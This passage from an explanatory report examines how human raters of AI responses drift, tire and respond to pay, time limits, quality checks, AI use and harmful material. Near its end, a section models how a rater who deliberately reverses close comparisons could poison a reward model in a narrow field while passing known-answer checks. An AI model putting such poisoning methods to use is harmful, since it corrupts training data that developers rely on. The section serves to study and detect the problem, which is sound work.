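If the early batches had an even mixture and the late ones had few positive tweets, runs would have grown about as much as they did even without any loss of attention. The same would have happened if a student had gradually become stricter about what counts as positive, which would be drift. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't give the mixture for each batch, but they have released the labels with their times. Other researchers could therefore shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones, which have the same mixture in random order.

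Abdulmumin and colleagues also tested whether the later tweets were harder. Agreement varied little with length, from 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest. It was the same for tweets that a language detector confidently classified as Setswana as for those it classified as more likely another language. But the students' most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, which the researchers attribute to indirect and ironic political comment. Neither test measures irony, so the batches may still have differed in content.

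The factor that best predicted agreement was how much time passed between the first and the last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at nearly the same time have similar energy and a similar idea of borderline cases. However, the students finished their labels for a tweet less than a day apart, on average, in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last, so the effect of anything else that changed between March and May would look like an effect of timing. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within a single batch would help to separate the effect of timing from other differences between batches.

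The largest drop in the table is also hard to explain as drift. Agreement falls from 0.98 for tweets the students labelled within a minute of each other to 0.80 for tweets they labelled within an hour, and a person's standards are unlikely to change much in an hour. All three students labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, which is unlikely unless they went through the list together. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but students in the same room could still have talked. If they did, the 0.98 overstates independent agreement, and part of the later fall came from the students starting to work apart. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern at least as well as shared energy does.

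Speed explains little of the change in agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. They seem to have become faster through practice. They chose their own hours, so an employer's time targets can't have caused the speedup.

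At ten seconds a tweet, the whole job took each student about ten hours over ten weeks, so long shifts are unlikely to have caused the decline. Boredom is a more plausible cause, and so is distraction, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh with the end of the semester. The study is good evidence that agreement can fall sharply while the overall figure still looks acceptable, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

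### Scoring the same item twice

Agreement between raters can fall because each rater has become less consistent or because their standards have drifted apart. A project can tell which only if raters score some items more than once, and few projects arrange this. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks contain no self-consistency data for human raters, even where several people scored each item. In their tests of LLM judges, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of MT-Bench comparisons. Nobody knows how often a person would do so, so we can't say whether the model is less consistent than human raters.

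Some recent projects did ask people to score items again. Their designs differ so much that the results don't form a ranking.

| Study | What raters judged | Time between scorings | Items repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two AI responses, 1 to 5 | At least 12 items | 3 for each of 8 raters | 67% to 79% the same |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Whether a phrase was annoying | Later in the same batch | 80 for each of 2 raters | 76% and 84% the same |
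| Kocmi and colleagues | Translations, 0 to 100 | Two months | The same documents, in the same order | Correlation of 0.40 |
| Gailit and colleagues | Subjectivity of texts, 0 to 100 | Four months | 250 for each of 2 raters | Correlations of 0.58 and 0.42 |

The study in the first row is the closest to ordinary work on AI responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how similar two chatbot responses were. Each person scored three of the pairs a second time, with the two responses swapped. In these 24 repeats, raters gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for similarity of form and 19 times for similarity of meaning, and no score moved by more than one point. Two different raters were within one point of each other only about 80 per cent of the time, so raters agreed with their own earlier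 scores more than with each other's. Some may have remembered their first answer, because the gap before the repeat was so short. Three repeats per person are also far too few to judge any individual's consistency.

For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two of their team label 1,000 uses of "rather than" in papers on language technology as annoying, legitimate or unsure. The raters did not know which papers the sentences came from. In each of two batches, 40 sentences that a rater had seen early reappeared later under new identifiers. One rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated sentences, and the other to 67.

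Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which shows no clear direction. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Since both raters found most uses legitimate, many of their matches were easy.

The raters' impressions of drift were unreliable. The first rater felt that the phrase grew more annoying each time, but their share of "annoying" labels showed no lasting rise over the 1,000 sentences. The pair labelled the two batches on different days. The second rater labelled 5.6 per cent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, but the share was flat within each batch. A tired rater would change during a session, so a jump between sessions looks more like a shift in standard, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much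 of it.

Zamaraeva and colleagues discuss several reasons why such shifts might happen. Repeated exposure to something mildly irritating can make people more sensitive to it. People also learn to notice patterns they missed at first. And in experiments, when examples of a category became rare, people stretched the category to include cases they would once have left out. A rater checking for rude chatbot responses might likewise start to mark curt ones as rude when the model improves, so the scores would show no improvement however much more polite the responses had become.

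Raters are less consistent when they repeat their scoring months later. When Kocmi and colleagues asked their raters to repeat Error Span Annotation after two months, the new scores correlated 0.40 with the old ones. Raters who had marked an error in a passage the first time did so again about 70 per cent of the time. Repeat scores correlated only 0.19 under MQM, the more detailed system in which specialists also classify each error. But MQM did better on a second measure, which uses only the order of the scores, with 0.21 against 0.15, so the experiment doesn't settle which method makes raters more consistent.

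Scores from two separate groups using Error Span Annotation had a correlation of 0.48, higher than the 0.40 between raters' own first and repeat scores. If raters' errors were independent and their standards stayed fixed, they should match their own earlier scores at least as closely as they match someone else's. A change in standards over the two months would explain the result, but so would differences between the groups. The repeat also used the original order, so the design could hide fatigue and sequence effects. A rater who was tired by the ninetieth passage, or influenced by the eighty-ninth, would have been in roughly the same position both times.

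Gailit and colleagues' correlations of 0.58 and 0.42 should be read with even more care. The researchers chose 250 of 1,000 texts for rescoring, and on 220 of those, one rater had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. Many of these texts were hard to score, and on others a rater had probably made a mistake. A random selection would almost certainly have produced higher correlations. On the 30 texts they added as a control, most scores changed by no more than 25 points.

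The same selection explains much of why the two raters' second scores correlated at 0.68, although their first scores for these texts had been almost unrelated and they had received no further training. When researchers pick out the worst disagreements and have those texts scored again, accidental slips mostly disappear, so agreement rises even if no rater has improved. A project that sends disputed items back to its raters and then reports the new agreement will make them look more consistent than they are.

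### What studies of exam markers add

No large experiment has assigned raters of AI responses to longer and shorter shifts, so the best evidence on fatigue comes from testing companies. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring speaking responses*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) assigned different shifts to 72 people who scored recordings from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The four schedules differed in the length of the working day and in how long people scored without a break. Shorter shifts and shorter sessions generally went with better scoring and with more recordings scored per hour. If that held for AI responses, long shifts would reduce both the quality of a developer's scores and the number of responses scored per hour.

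Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, used monitoring records from the live marking of a national writing test, taken by 14-year-olds in England in 2008, to study whether markers' severity changed over time. They found no significant overall trend towards harsher or more lenient marking, but individual markers' severity did change significantly. Presumably some became stricter while others became more lenient, so a manager who checked only the average for the whole panel would have missed these changes.

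How far these findings apply to raters of AI responses depends on the process. Everyone needs rest, so fatigue probably affects people who read chatbot answers too. But raters can skim text, whereas they have to listen to speech at the speaker's pace, so fatigue may harm the scoring of text more and be harder to detect. Exam markers also score many answers to the same few questions against a settled standard. A rater of AI responses may go from a cover letter to a question about chemotherapy in five minutes, using a guide that changed last week to score models that improve every few months. Scores of AI responses could easily drift more as a result, but no study has measured the difference.

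### How drift turns into a difference between models

Suppose two models are equally good and a panel would give each an average of 4.00 on the first day. The panel then becomes stricter, and its scores fall by 0.05 with each batch. The developer has model A scored in batches 1 to 4 and model B in batches 5 to 8.

| Model | Average in each of its batches | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00, 3.95, 3.90, 3.85 | 3.925 |
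| B | 3.80, 3.75, 3.70, 3.65 | 3.725 |

Model B appears 0.2 points worse and, as with a strict panel, scoring more responses wouldn't remove the gap.

Mixing the models' responses in random order from the beginning removes the bias, and both models then average about 3.825. One model will still have slightly more responses in the later batches by chance, but with 100 responses per model, this would typically create a gap of less than 0.02 between the average scores. Putting equal numbers of responses from each model in every batch prevents this gap.

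Random order still leaves both averages 0.175 lower than they would have been by the first day's standard. This matters when the developer compares them with a score from another time. If last year's model scored 3.90 in a single batch with a fresh panel, both new models would appear worse than it, although they are better by the same standard. Both would also miss the required average if a model had to score 3.9 before release.

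Random order also fully protects the comparison only if drift affects both models equally. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that drift shifts all groups of items alike, but their second rater's labels suggest otherwise. That rater found none of the uses from 2019 papers annoying in either batch, while the share for 2026 papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent, so the difference between the two groups nearly doubled during the project. The same could happen when comparing chatbots if one model has a verbal habit that raters gradually come to hate. Random order would still give each model the same mixture of fresh and weary raters, but the size of the gap between the models' scores would depend on how long the raters had been working.

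### Breaks, session limits and repeat items

Ling and colleagues' experiment is the strongest argument for limiting the length of both scoring sessions and the working day. It doesn't establish the right limit for scoring AI responses. These vary from one line to several pages, so a limit in minutes probably makes more sense than a limit on the number of responses. Short sessions may also spare raters some strain.

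Breaks help with fatigue but do little for drift. In the sentiment study, the students divided the later batches into more sessions with longer rests between them, and agreement was lowest in those batches. The rests may not have caused the low agreement, but they didn't prevent it. A rater who returns after a week has to recall what a 4 means, so it seems sensible to have them reread the anchors and score a few practice items first, though none of these studies tested that.

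Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters complete a batch within a fixed period, and that managers watch for lengthening runs. Both measures require almost no extra resources, but neither has been tested. A common period would help if raters' standards change together over time. But if the students agreed almost perfectly because they sat side by side, bringing raters closer together would raise agreement by making their judgements less independent, without making the scores more accurate. Lengthening runs are a good reason to look more closely at a rater, provided that somebody first checks what runs would occur by chance.

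Repeat items measure both fatigue and drift with little extra work, though they can't prevent either. They made up about 7 per cent of the labels in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, and about the same share in Qiu and colleagues' study. A project needs more repeats to detect a smaller shift. If a third of repeated scores move by one point, as they did for overall similarity in Qiu and colleagues' study, 40 repeats will measure the average shift to within about 0.18 points either way. That is enough to detect the fall of 0.35 between the first and eighth batches in the example above, but detecting the fall of 0.05 from one batch to the next would take about 500 repeats.

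The repeats should come from the first batch and appear in every later one, spaced widely enough that raters don't remember their scores. Memory may be less of a problem over longer gaps. After four months, the two raters in Gailit and colleagues' study recognised some of the texts, but neither could remember what scores they had given.

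## How pay, time limits and checks shape the scores

Breaks and repeat items take time that somebody has to pay for. Some vendors pay only for the time they expect a task to take, and some check raters' work in ways that can reward a safe score more than an honest one. These incentives can change the scores even when raters understand the guide and want to follow it.

### Pay and unpaid waiting

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year.

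Sixty-six per cent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits unpaid for another three averages $13.59 an hour. With eight hours of unpaid waiting, the average is $11.76.

When waiting is unpaid, raters lose money by turning down a task. A rater who knows nothing about tax law can skip an answer about it and perhaps wait an hour for the next task, or give the answer a plausible score and be paid.

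Tasks that workers aren't adequately trained for seem to be common. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46 per cent of respondents said they got such tasks every week, including 20 per cent who got them several times a day and 26 per cent who got them several times a week. Another 37 per cent said it happened at least once a month. The survey's figure of 87 per cent who "regularly" got such tasks counts everyone who didn't answer "never", so the 46 per cent is a better measure of how many people the problem regularly affects.

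AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and people with complaints were probably more likely to see the survey and respond, so the percentages can't be taken as estimates for all American data workers. They also cover data work in general, including writing and judging search results, and don't separate the people who score AI responses from other workers. The survey is better evidence that certain practices exist, because respondents worked for 28 vendors and some described the rules in detail.

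### Time limits

Raters on an hourly wage earn the same per hour however fast they work, while raters paid a fixed sum per task double their hourly earnings by working twice as fast. Many vendors combine the two systems by paying an hourly rate and setting an expected time for each task.

In the survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet such a target, and more than half of those said it often left too little time for accurate work. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, and said Telus paid for five minutes even if the check took ten. Another Telus worker reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, a check that took ten minutes would pay the equivalent of $7 an hour.

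Some projects on the Outlier platform had a harsher rule, under which a task expired and paid nothing if the worker exceeded the maximum time. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. Under that rule, a worker with ten minutes left has a strong reason to report a borderline response as a failure by the model.

Competition between vendors adds to the pressure to work quickly. A worker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled the head of Google rating projects telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The stated reason was that the company hadn't yet secured the project.

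Short time limits probably harm scoring on some criteria more than others. A rater can judge tone while reading, but checking a date or a source may take several extra minutes. If rushed raters skip those checks, fluent responses with factual errors will score too high for accuracy.

Time limits also affect which responses get scored. More than 60 per cent of respondents skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because they had too little time, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. Skipping is more honest than guessing, but if raters mostly skip long responses, a model's average score will mainly reflect its short responses.

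These are workers' own accounts, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity didn't measure anyone's accuracy. To test the effect of time limits directly, researchers could plant errors in some responses, randomly assign raters five or ten minutes per response, and count the errors each group caught. They could test pay in the same way, by randomly assigning raters an hourly rate or a fixed sum per task.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

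GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, is one of Google's vendors. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* gives results from the raters' own pay survey. Generalists earned $17.47 an hour on average, and super raters, most of whom have higher degrees, earned $21.85. Some super raters hired in 2023 had started at $28 to $32.

About 70 per cent of promoted raters got no raise. According to the letter, some raters turned down reviewer positions because they paid too little for the extra responsibility. If the most experienced people refuse these positions, less experienced people will check the scores.

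In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, the former teacher who had become a super rater, helped send colleagues a union survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, Fraizer reports, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours. Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 the next Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job.

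Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, describes the union's case to the federal labour board. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had banned talk of wages in its online forums while allowing other subjects unrelated to work, and had fired Levario for raising the issue. According to Levario, the company said it fired him for breaking the new policy. Google replied that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for employment conditions, and that Google audits whether its suppliers comply with a code of conduct.

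GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, the month The Guardian published its account of the raters, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. Several workers had already complained about pay and conditions. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who lost his job on 12 September, told AFP that the company wanted "docile annotators". GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google again said that the employer was responsible. The timing alone doesn't show that the complaints caused the dismissals, since GlobalLogic had laid off hundreds of workers earlier that year.

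Whatever the reason, losing so many people can affect the scores. If GlobalLogic still had about 1,400 raters, as it did in May, it dismissed more than one in six. The remaining raters could be stricter or more lenient as a group than the old panel, which would distort comparisons between a model scored before the dismissals and one scored after.

Raters who expect sudden dismissal also have reason to avoid scores that attract attention. Rachael Sawyer, who worked at GlobalLogic through a subcontractor, told Fraizer that people learned of layoffs when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning.

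Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators had to maintain 97 per cent accuracy and were forbidden to ask each other too many questions. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described the same target to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and said the instructions did not cover the range of AI responses that workers had to rate.

Neither source explains how GlobalLogic calculates accuracy. If accuracy means matching another person's score exactly, 97 per cent is unrealistic for difficult items. The three professional linguists who scored translations for M-GATE matched each other only 51 per cent of the time. Raters could reach 97 per cent if the checked items were easy or close scores counted as correct, but they could also reach it by learning to predict the expected score.

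### What specialists can earn

Advertised pay for specialists is much higher. In October 2026, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

The pay rate depends heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from public job listings. The table shows the highest and lowest platform medians in four fields on 4 December 2026.

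| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180, Handshake AI | $37, Invisible |
| Finance and accounting | $180, Surge AI | $18, Volga Partners |
| Law | $141, IXO | $20, RWS TrainAI Community |
| Software and IT | $110, IXO | $30, Rise Data Labs |

Platforms recruit in different countries, which may explain some of the pay gap between them, but large differences remain when AITraining.jobs counts only jobs open to US residents. Among those jobs, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work.

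These are advertised rates, and an advertisement may not lead to any work. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 listings by the platform Mindrift, which calls them "gigs", between March and July 2025. None of them promised work. A lawyer who gets one hour of work at $141 after three unpaid hours of tests and waiting would average about $35 an hour.

CTV News describes a Venezuelan data worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task across five platforms. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour.

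High pay may attract people who can spot errors that a generalist would miss, provided the vendor checks their qualifications. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English did worse than people the researchers recruited locally.

### Known-answer items, attention checks and second reviewers

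A *known-answer item* is one for which the project has already chosen the correct score or label. Raters see it among ordinary items and usually don't know which it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four such items when crowd workers labelled quotations about COVID vaccination. All four were quotations on which earlier readers had agreed strongly. In one, a parent described encouraging their children to vaccinate the grandchildren, and the expected label was "Family & Friends".

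A rater who gets an easy check item wrong has probably misunderstood the task. But easy items are a poor test of how well a rater handles doubtful cases, and hard ones may penalise raters for being right. If the experts who set the expected score missed a wrong dose in an answer about chemotherapy and so gave it a 4, a rater who notices the dose and gives it a 1 will fail the check.

Known-answer items can also reward cautious scoring. If a project accepts any score within one point of the expected one, and most responses deserve a 3, 4 or 5, a rater can pass nearly every check by always giving a 4. Requiring an exact match would catch this, but it would also fail many careful raters.

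An *attention check* tells the rater which answer to select. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, each set of 30 posts contained three attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of them.

If the same rule applied to a five-point scale, a rater who clicked at random would avoid exclusion about 10 per cent of the time. A rater who read half the items and clicked at random on the rest would avoid it about 65 per cent of the time. A rater who skimmed every item for instructions would always pass, even if they judged none of the responses properly.

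A *second reviewer* reads another rater's work and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Reviewers can catch problems that automatic checks miss, such as an explanation that contradicts its score. But raters then have an incentive to give scores they expect the reviewer to agree with.

Suppose a rater spots a subtle error and thinks the response deserves a 2. The rater expects four reviewers out of five to miss the error and favour a 4, and the fifth to favour a 2. Reviewers reject any score more than one point from their own.

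| Score the rater gives | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 20% |

The safest score is a 3, although neither the rater nor any reviewer believes it is right. A rater who often chooses it will look like someone who tends to score near the middle of the scale, and measured agreement will rise as raters report their real judgments less often.

Written explanations help if reviewers have time to read them and enough knowledge to follow them. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers often advised workers to raise their average by completing more tasks well, because a proper appeal took too much work.

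Only 14 per cent of the workers surveyed found their employers' requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, mostly without pay. Krista Pawloski, who works on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that platforms withhold the reasons for suspensions to stop scammers from adapting. That is a reasonable concern, but without an explanation, honest raters can't tell whether they misread the guide or disagreed with a reviewer.

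A project can reduce these problems by having the second person score the response before seeing the first score. When a rater fails a check, the project can also look at the rater's other work and ask for an explanation. This costs more than automatic suspension, but it gives a rater who found a real error the chance to say so.

### Raters who use AI

Vendors usually forbid raters to use AI, because developers are paying for human judgement. Cox reported in September 2026 that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for breaking this rule. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that this was almost the only offence that led to quick dismissal. Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

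An internal document bars reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI detection tool, because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers also can't use AI themselves, even to correct grammar. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell raters which signs made them suspicious. The vendor Mercor told Cox that it removes people from a project once it confirms they used AI on a task.

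Most of these signs appear in written comments, and a score of 4 without a comment looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. A rater may also score a response honestly and use AI only to write the explanation, so a suspicious comment doesn't prove that a model chose the score.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those had noticed AI use. Their most common clues were AI-like style and unusually fast work, and only five used automatic detectors. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

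Two newer studies try to measure how common AI use is. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each, and looked for signs of AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) surveyed a general sample of Prolific workers and examined ChatGPT histories donated by workers who used the chatbot at least once a week.

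| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Velutharambath and colleagues | Crowd workers who relied on AI to produce text, estimated in 2023 | 30% to 40% |
| Earlier work cited by Velutharambath and colleagues | Prolific workers who said they used AI for open-ended questions, 2025 | 34% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Prolific participants flagged for AI use | 8% |
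| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | MTurk participants flagged for AI use | 84% |
| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Prolific workers who said they had ever used AI on a submission | 11% |
| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Weekly ChatGPT users whose histories showed they had ever done so | 68% |
| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Submissions by those weekly users that involved AI | 1% |

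The last two figures are compatible because one counts people and the other counts submissions. Someone who used AI on two of 200 submissions has "ever" used it, but completed 99 per cent of their submissions without it.

The 11 per cent is harder to reconcile with the 68 per cent. If the donated histories are typical of weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, both figures can be right only if at most one Prolific worker in six used ChatGPT every week. That seems too few, so some workers probably denied using AI when asked. The 1 per cent may also be too low, because ChatGPT histories don't show use of other chatbots, and workers who cheated often may have been less willing to donate their histories.

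The alarming MTurk figure may not represent 49 separate people, because about 41 per cent of the participants had closely related internet addresses. This suggests that some were working together or that one person controlled several accounts.

All these figures come from research platforms, where the penalties differ from those at Mercor. In the donated histories, the researchers found 60 AI-assisted submissions that broke a study's explicit ban on AI and had a known payment decision. All 60 were approved and paid. Raters who face immediate removal may use AI less often, or hide it better.

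Some safeguards against raters using AI work even when the only output is a score. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* blocked known AI browsing agents and flagged participants who selected and copied an item's text. Participants could still photograph the screen with a phone.

Lauzon said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that GlobalLogic told its raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. This is one dismissed worker's account, but the practice would seriously weaken a check on Gemini's accuracy. If Gemini gives a wrong date and then repeats it to the rater, the rater will mark it as correct.

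Raters' use of AI can also make scores look more reliable than they are. If three raters copy the same model's score, they will agree perfectly but provide no more information than that one score.

### Random and deliberately wrong scores

Careless work can be common where recruitment is loose. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor quality. The study still had to pay everyone, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

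Deliberately wrong scores are harder to detect. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random without paying attention or picked the worst one on purpose, to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

For a comparison between two models, the contractor is probably right. Suppose honest raters prefer model A's response to model B's 70 per cent of the time. The table shows A's win rate when some of the comparisons come from people who choose at random, or from people who always pick the response an honest rater would reject.

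| Share of bad comparisons | A's win rate with random choices | A's win rate with reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 69% | 68% |
| 20% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |

One rater among hundreds who deliberately chose wrongly would hardly change the result. Random choices shrink the gap between the models but never reverse it. The worse model comes out ahead once more than half of all choices are reversed.

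A saboteur does more damage when each item has only one rater, as is common with training data. Each comparison the saboteur reverses then trains the reward model to score a worse response higher, and no second rating offsets it. If the saboteur handles most of the prompts in a narrow field, such as questions in a less common language, the reward model could learn the wrong preference there even though the overall figures look normal.

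Known-answer items would catch a rater who always picks the worst response, unless the rater recognised the items. They would also catch random choices fairly quickly, because someone choosing at random on ten pairs with an obvious winner would get eight or more right only about 5 per cent of the time. A saboteur who answered the obvious pairs correctly and reversed only the close ones would be much harder to find, because honest raters often disagree about close pairs too.

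## What the work does to raters

The rules about pay, speed and checks affect raters' lives as well as their scores. Raters complain of monotony, insecure work and having to read about violence and abuse. Few researchers have measured how monotony or insecurity affects people who score AI responses. There is more research on the effects of disturbing material, but most of it is about *content moderators*, who decide whether posts may stay on a social media site.

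### Repetitive scoring

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, included a voluntary survey about the annotation work, which 11 paid annotators answered. All 11 agreed that the work was enjoyable and engaging, and six also agreed that it was repetitive. Eight thought the pay was fair, and the other three neither agreed nor disagreed.

This is weak evidence about full-time rating, because only eleven people answered, they were answering the researchers who had employed them, and none of the questions measured stress or exhaustion. The other direct evidence is even weaker, such as the three students who felt tired after comparing AI-written stories.

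To test properly whether scoring harmless responses causes burnout, researchers would give a standard burnout questionnaire to people who do this work all day, and repeat it some months later. Very few such studies exist. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and labelling harmful text, with much less from people who compare chatbot responses.

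Research on other monotonous work gives some reason to expect that raters feel strain. In 2008 the psychologists Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed experiments on vigilance, in which people watch a display for rare signals. They concluded that such tasks look easy but are mentally demanding and stressful. The comparison with rating is loose, because a rater reads a different text each time and has to judge every one. It fits best when nearly every response is good and the rater is looking for an occasional error. The experiment with TOEFL markers is no better a guide to strain, because it measured their work and not how they felt.

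### Insecurity, surveillance and what people value

Most of the evidence on job insecurity comes from workers themselves. American data workers, for example, reported suspensions to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Mophat Okinyi reported that the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. He is one of 19 data workers who have investigated their own workplaces for Data Workers' Inquiry, an international research project.

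Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, blames long hours for eye and back problems, anxiety and depression among labellers. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, he describes people working 20 hours a day or six days a week, sometimes unsure they will be paid. Because these labellers face long hours, low pay and uncertainty together, his account can't show which of them causes the health problems.

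Some workers also object to how closely platforms watch them. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Scale AI's Outlier platform. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) described the accusation as spying on AI trainers. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reported that the complaints concern identity checks and tracking. Scale AI rejected the complaints the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November.

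A worker who has to accept monitoring to get paid has agreed to it only in a limited sense. The complaints don't show whether monitoring also makes raters ill. A vendor could test this by comparing stress among raters on similar projects with and without screen monitoring.

People also have good reasons to choose this work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity criticize the industry but report that data workers value the work's flexibility and accessibility. Some raters with full-time jobs do it in the evenings for extra money, and the *PRIMEAPE* survey shows that the tasks can be interesting.

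Flexible work benefits raters most when they can afford to turn tasks down. Roukaya al-Hammada's report for Data Workers' Inquiry, on Syrian refugees in Lebanon, takes its title from a worker's remark: "If I had another job I would not accept Data Annotation Tasks". A lawyer who rates answers two evenings a week and a refugee with no other income may do similar tasks, but their average wellbeing would not accurately describe either of them.

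### Reading about violence and abuse

Raters can come across disturbing material in a user's prompt, in a response, or in a conversation they have deliberately steered towards it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that vendors may move people between labelling harmful content and comparing responses, so some raters may already be distressed when they start. Nobody outside the vendors knows how often this happens, because public sources rarely show who has done which tasks.

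*Trauma behind the algorithm* (Ryan, July 2026) is a philosophical study of what prolonged exposure is like. Mark Ryan, a researcher at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, uses phenomenology, which examines experience from the point of view of the person having it. Ryan did no new interviews but drew on earlier interview studies and press reports. Most of the people in them moderated images and videos on social media.

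These moderators often couldn't tell whether a clip showed a real attack or actors, and some stopped caring. Many became numb. Others felt helpless because they could see someone suffering but could not intervene. Ryan links this helplessness to *compassion fatigue*, the feeling of being overwhelmed after repeatedly witnessing suffering. One employer looked for applicants with strong emotional responses because they would recognise harmful content, but moderators also had to put those emotions aside after each shift.

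The physical effects included nausea, crying, insomnia and nightmares. One person had auditory hallucinations. Some turned to drugs, alcohol or overeating. One moderator, who watched 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, said the strain built up over months even though the content stayed much the same.

Several people blamed the work for the end of a relationship or marriage. One found it hard to spend time with his son because it brought back memories of child abuse material. Others kept their experiences from friends and family to avoid burdening them, which also cut the workers off from people who might have helped.

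Accounts like these can show what forms the harm takes and suggest how it develops, but they can't show how common it is. Ten harrowing interviews could come from a workforce of 20 or 20,000. Reporters look for people with something to tell, and Ryan selected from what they had published. Without a comparison group, the accounts also can't show how many of these people would have had insomnia or a failed marriage in another job.

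Ryan argues that the analysis also applies to text, though it focuses on images. A rater who reads a chatbot's violent story at least knows that nobody was hurt, but the prompts on a programme like Project Lily come from real users. A rater who reads a message from someone considering suicide can escalate the task but may never learn what happened to that person, which could produce much the same helplessness.

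### Distress and the amount of exposure

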